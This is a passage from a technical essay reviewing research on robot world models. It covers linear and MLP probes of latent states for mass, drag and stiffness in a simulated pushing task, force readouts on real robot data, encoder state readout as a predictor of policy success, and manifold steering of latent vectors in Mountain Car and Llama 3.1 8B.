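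MLP probes could not recover stiffness from that model either. However, they also scored 0.00 for mass, where the linear probe scored 0.21. They were evidently poor probes, so their failure on stiffness is weak evidence that the information was missing altogether.

### Prediction horizon and regularisation

Tan and colleagues also varied how far ahead the models predicted. The table gives the readout of position, then velocity, for models that received only images, at two SIGReg weights.

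| Latent vectors predicted | SIGReg weight 0.1 | SIGReg weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | 0.05, 0.11 | 0.85, 0.30 |
| Next step, by three separate heads | 0.34, 0.18 | 0.91, 0.39 |
| 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead | 0.90, 0.35 | 0.99, 0.64 |

The models with three heads (the output layers that make the predictions) are a control, because prediction has the same total weight in their loss as in that of the models with three horizons. The extra weight explains part of the improvement, but the longer horizons added much more.

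Velocity matters more for longer forecasts. With a drag of 2, two objects whose speeds differ by 1 unit per second are about 0.05 units further apart after one step and 0.40 units after 16. If the latent vector encodes position linearly, ignoring this difference produces about 70 times as much squared error after 16 steps as after one.

Stronger SIGReg regularisation lowered the readouts in the model that received and predicted every sensor. When the SIGReg weight rose from 0.005 to 0.3, the readout of stiffness fell from 0.57 to 0.13, of mass from 0.32 to 0.14 and of velocity from 0.80 to 0.54. A plausible reason is that PokeWorld has few moving parts, while SIGReg pushes the encoder to fill all 128 latent dimensions. The effect depends on the environment. LeWorldModel predicts only the next step with a SIGReg weight of 0.1, and linear probes still read positions well on Push-T.

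### Forecasts can follow drag without a linear readout

The model with every input and target had a drag readout of only 0.12 on contact windows. On a separate set of pure glides, the readout was much better but still well below the GRU's 0.99. Yet the model's forecasts on those glides depended on drag almost exactly as they should, with a slope ratio of 1.04. The forecasts were somewhat too short overall, like model A's in the example.

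The model's design suggests how this can happen. To predict 16 steps ahead, it multiplies its state by a matrix and adds a term for the actions. Tan and colleagues then read the object's position from the prediction with a linear probe. The forecast displacement is therefore a linear function of the state, apart from the action term. For a gliding object, the true displacement over a time T is

D = v(1 − e^(−γT))/γ

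Suppose the state holds v and D but has no separate coordinate for drag. The forecast is perfect, and D/v determines the drag γ. But a linear probe for drag gets an R² of 0 if the object is equally likely to glide in opposite directions, because of the same symmetry that hid target distance in the rail example. An MLP probe could recover the drag from D/v.

The same model ignored drag in another test, where the finger was still pushing the object at the start of the forecast and then withdrew. The slope ratio for the glide that followed was about −0.03. The model had probably learned to extend a slowdown visible in recent frames without storing drag as a lasting property of the object, so whether it uses drag depends on what it has just observed.

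The design can also prevent a model from using a readable quantity. This model predicts the difference between two action sequences, A₁ and A₀, as

W(φ(A₁) − φ(A₀))

where φ turns the actions into a vector and W is a learned matrix. The model's state cancels out, so the predicted effect of pushing instead of retreating can't depend on stiffness. Its measured slope ratio was 0.00, despite the stiffness readout of 0.50.

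### A readable parameter can have the wrong effect

Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets that depend directly on the parameters. For drag, the target was the change in log speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ. A linear probe then read drag almost perfectly on glides, but the model forecast longer glides when drag was higher, when higher drag should shorten them. This is the clearest example of a parameter that a probe can read but the model uses incorrectly. The model also received the object's true position and velocity and had a nonlinear prediction head, so the extra targets may not have caused the error.

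A fairer comparison keeps those features the same. In the table, the baseline has the same inputs and type of head, and the last model also receives the true parameters. The slope ratios for mass and stiffness describe the predicted effect of a new action, and the drag ratio describes the glide after the finger withdraws.

| Measurement | Baseline | Extra targets | True parameters given |
|---|---|---|---|
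| Mass: readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness: readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag: readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much more readable but changed the forecasts less. Results for stiffness were better, probably because the models already had to predict peak force. Even the model that was given the true mass had a slope ratio of only 0.56, so missing information was not the only problem.

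To find out what else limited the forecasts, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained two new kinds of prediction head. One learned to predict future latent vectors, and the other learned to predict how much further the object moves when the finger pushes it. A head that predicts no effect has a relative error of 1. On the model with extra targets, the error was 0.34 for the latent-vector head and 0.19 for the push-effect head. Giving the latent-vector head the true parameters lowered its error only to 0.33. Tan and colleagues conclude that the head's training objective limits these forecasts more than the representation does.

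But the second kind of head also reached an error of 0.19 on the baseline model, where its slope ratio for mass was 0.06 instead of 0.60. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting a push's typical effect better, not from using mass. The slope ratio is still needed to check whether mass is used, because neither a low forecast error nor a high readout shows this.

### Force readings from real robots

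Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of real robot recordings with camera images and force measurements. They trained on 2,947 recordings from one type of arm and tested on 12 tasks left out of training. The table gives the R² for force.

| Inputs | Extra targets | Current force | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | −0.28 | −0.15 |
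| Image | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Image, pose, force | None | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Image, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Image, pose, force | Untrained model | 0.91 | 0.38 |

An untrained encoder passed the force reading through to its latent vector, but after training without force as a target, the force reading was no longer readable on new tasks. The arm's position stayed readable after the same training, with an R² of 0.96. It was easy to predict because the recorded action was the arm's next pose. This supports the idea that training tends to drop inputs that are hard to predict.

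Predicting force from images alone was not enough here, unlike predicting touch in PokeWorld. The small, grey images may not have shown enough about force. A second type of arm gave similar results, with an R² of 0.56 for the model that received and predicted force and negative scores for the others. RH20T has no labels for mass, drag or stiffness, so this experiment supports the finding about readout but doesn't test how forecasts use hidden parameters.

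### LeWorldModel's planning gap on Two-Room

In Two-Room, the agent is a dot that moves between two rooms through a door. Maes and colleagues found that linear probes predicted its position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996 and a mean squared error of 0.008 for both. PLDM still planned better. So did DINO-WM, although its linear correlation was only 0.824. (Its MLP probe reached 0.999.)

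Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may be a poor fit for a simple scene like this one, because it pushes 192 latent coordinates towards a Gaussian when the agent's position needs only two. They also argue that the equal probe scores rule out a less informative representation as the cause, and point to the predictor or the planning procedure instead. These explanations are compatible, because a latent vector can contain the exact position and still give the planner misleading distances.

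Even a perfect map of position would not guarantee good plans. Suppose the agent is 1 m left of the wall, the goal is directly opposite, 1 m right of the wall, and the door is 3 m further along the wall. The straight-line distance to the goal is 2 m from the start and 3.2 m from the door, so a plan that ends at the door looks worse than staying still. This problem can affect all three models, so it doesn't explain why LeWorldModel did worse.

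Researchers could narrow down the cause by applying the position probe to the predictor's final latent vectors and comparing the decoded positions with those in the simulator. Wrong positions would suggest an error in the predictor. If the positions were right but the planner still chose poor actions, the latent distance or the search would be the more likely problem.

### Nine encoders: better state readout, better policies

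There is also good evidence that how well physical state can be read from an encoder's features predicts control performance. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretrained image encoders, including CLIP, R3M (trained on videos of people handling objects) and two versions of DINO. They trained linear layers to predict the simulator's state from each encoder's features. The state included object positions, orientations, shapes and materials, the robot's joint angles and gripper pose, and the lighting. For each quantity, they rescaled the encoders' results so that the worst got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged across quantities to score each encoder.

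They then trained a policy on each frozen encoder with 50 demonstrations per task. The correlation between state score and policy success was 0.69 on MetaWorld, 0.76 on RoboCasa, and 0.87 and 0.69 for two robots in SimplerEnv, for an average of 0.753. The best alternative predictor, training a policy on five demonstrations and testing it briefly, had an average correlation of 0.347. Correlations for image classification, segmentation and depth estimation scores averaged about zero.

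Dong and colleagues also checked how serious the ranking mistakes were. For each encoder, they found the largest gap in success rate between it and any encoder that the state score wrongly ranked above or below it. These gaps averaged 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the best alternative. In a smaller test with five encoders, the simulated state scores also correlated strongly with success on a physical arm.

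With only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.93, although similar results in four settings make a chance finding less likely. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues added state prediction to policy training on MetaWorld, and success rates rose by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points for all five encoders they tried. Compared with the correlation, this is stronger evidence that learning the state helps control.

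These results are consistent with PokeWorld because they compare different encoders. A policy trained on a frozen encoder can't use information that the encoder has lost, and with few demonstrations it may not learn to extract information that is encoded in a complicated way. Encoders with better readouts should therefore tend to support better policies, even if each policy doesn't use all the information in its encoder's output.

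For example, four encoders might preserve both a target's position and a lamp's brightness with R² values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while their policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of trials, respectively. The R² values for both quantities would then have a correlation of 1 with the success rate, even though changing the lamp's brightness might have no effect on any of the policies.

Dong and colleagues' own tests fit this explanation. On MetaWorld, removing object position from the state score raised its correlation with success from 0.69 to 0.73, while removing lighting lowered it to 0.67. The robots are unlikely to have needed the lighting more than the position of the objects, so the score probably works because it measures the general quality of an encoder.

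PokeWorld shows a similar trend across the three models compared, with readouts and slope ratios rising together for all three parameters. An engineer choosing between encoders can reasonably start with the one that has the best state readout, but checking whether a particular robot uses target distance requires testing that robot's policy.

The trend also has exceptions. For one of the SimplerEnv robots, the state score was too high for the MAE encoder, which predicted object pose and shape best but poorly predicted the quantities more closely related to success.

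### Steering a car along a curved path

A more direct way to test whether the model uses a quantity is to change only that quantity in the latent vector and then run the rest of the model. The maze agent's injected states changed many quantities at once. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) set out to steer a world model for Mountain Car, a simple control task in which a car has to build up speed to escape a valley. The interpretability company Goodfire presents an interactive version in *The World Inside Neural Networks*.

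The encoder turns each image into a latent vector of 64 numbers. In a PCA plot, these vectors form a string, with nearby car positions next to each other. Wurgaft and colleagues divided the car's range into 100 short intervals, averaged the latent vectors in each and fitted a smooth curve, or spline, through the averages. To move the car from one position to another, they replaced its latent vector with successive points along this curve.

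The interactive version compares this path with a straight line between the starting and final latent vectors, and with a path that follows the direction of a linear probe for position.

A linear probe and a decoder can give different positions for the same latent vector. Suppose an encoder represents a car at position x as (x, x²). A linear probe can read the position perfectly from the first coordinate. On a straight line between the latent vectors for x = −1 and x = 1, the midpoint is (0, 1), and the probe correctly reads 0. But the encoder represents a car at 0 as (0, 0), and the vectors it produces closest to (0, 1) are for cars at −0.71 and 0.71. A decoder that interpolates between familiar states might draw two faint cars at the midpoint, then jump from the left one to the right one as the path continues.

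The probe's direction can also lead to the wrong endpoint. Moving the car from −1 to 0.5 along this direction adds 1.5 to the first coordinate, which changes the latent vector from (−1, 1) to (0.5, 1). The probe's output is then 0.5, but the closest real latent vector belongs to a car at about 0.88. The straight line ends at the correct vector, (0.5, 0.25), but only the spline passes through (x, x²) for every position on the way, so each of its steps corresponds to a real state.

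Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in Mountain Car. The car moved smoothly up the hill along the spline, but along the straight line it blurred and then jumped to the endpoint. A linear probe read position with an R² of about 0.95, even though a straight path between two positions did not pass through the positions between them.

However, according to Goodfire's caption, each frame in the interactive version is a blend of the 20 real frames with the closest latent vectors, so it doesn't show what the world model would predict. The blend becomes blurred wherever no single real state is close, regardless of what the model would predict there. The paper describes its own frames as decoded. If they came from the model's trained decoder, they are better evidence of what the model uses.

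The paper also reports that distances along the latent curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along a curve of the model's "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line latent distances. But for Mountain Car, Wurgaft and colleagues define behaviour as position probabilities calculated from the latent vector's distances to points on the fitted curve. The 0.99 correlation is therefore between two descriptions of the same latent vectors and isn't a test of the predictor.

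Their experiments on a language model do measure its outputs. They steered Llama 3.1 8B between days of the week, which form a loop in its latent space. Steering along the loop moved the model's answer through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days and sometimes favour unrelated words. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the straight-line method replaced the whole latent vector, while the curved method changed only 64 principal components and so kept more of the original prompt's information.

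Steering a robot would need a similar precaution, because a point on the fitted curve is an average over many images, and replacing a latent vector with it could erase the target or another object. Adding the difference between two points on the curve would preserve more of the original scene. In PokeWorld, researchers could average the predictor's states at each level of drag for objects with the same position and velocity, then subtract a low-drag average from a high-drag one and add the result to a state. If the model uses drag correctly, its forecast glides should shorten by the amount the simulator predicts.
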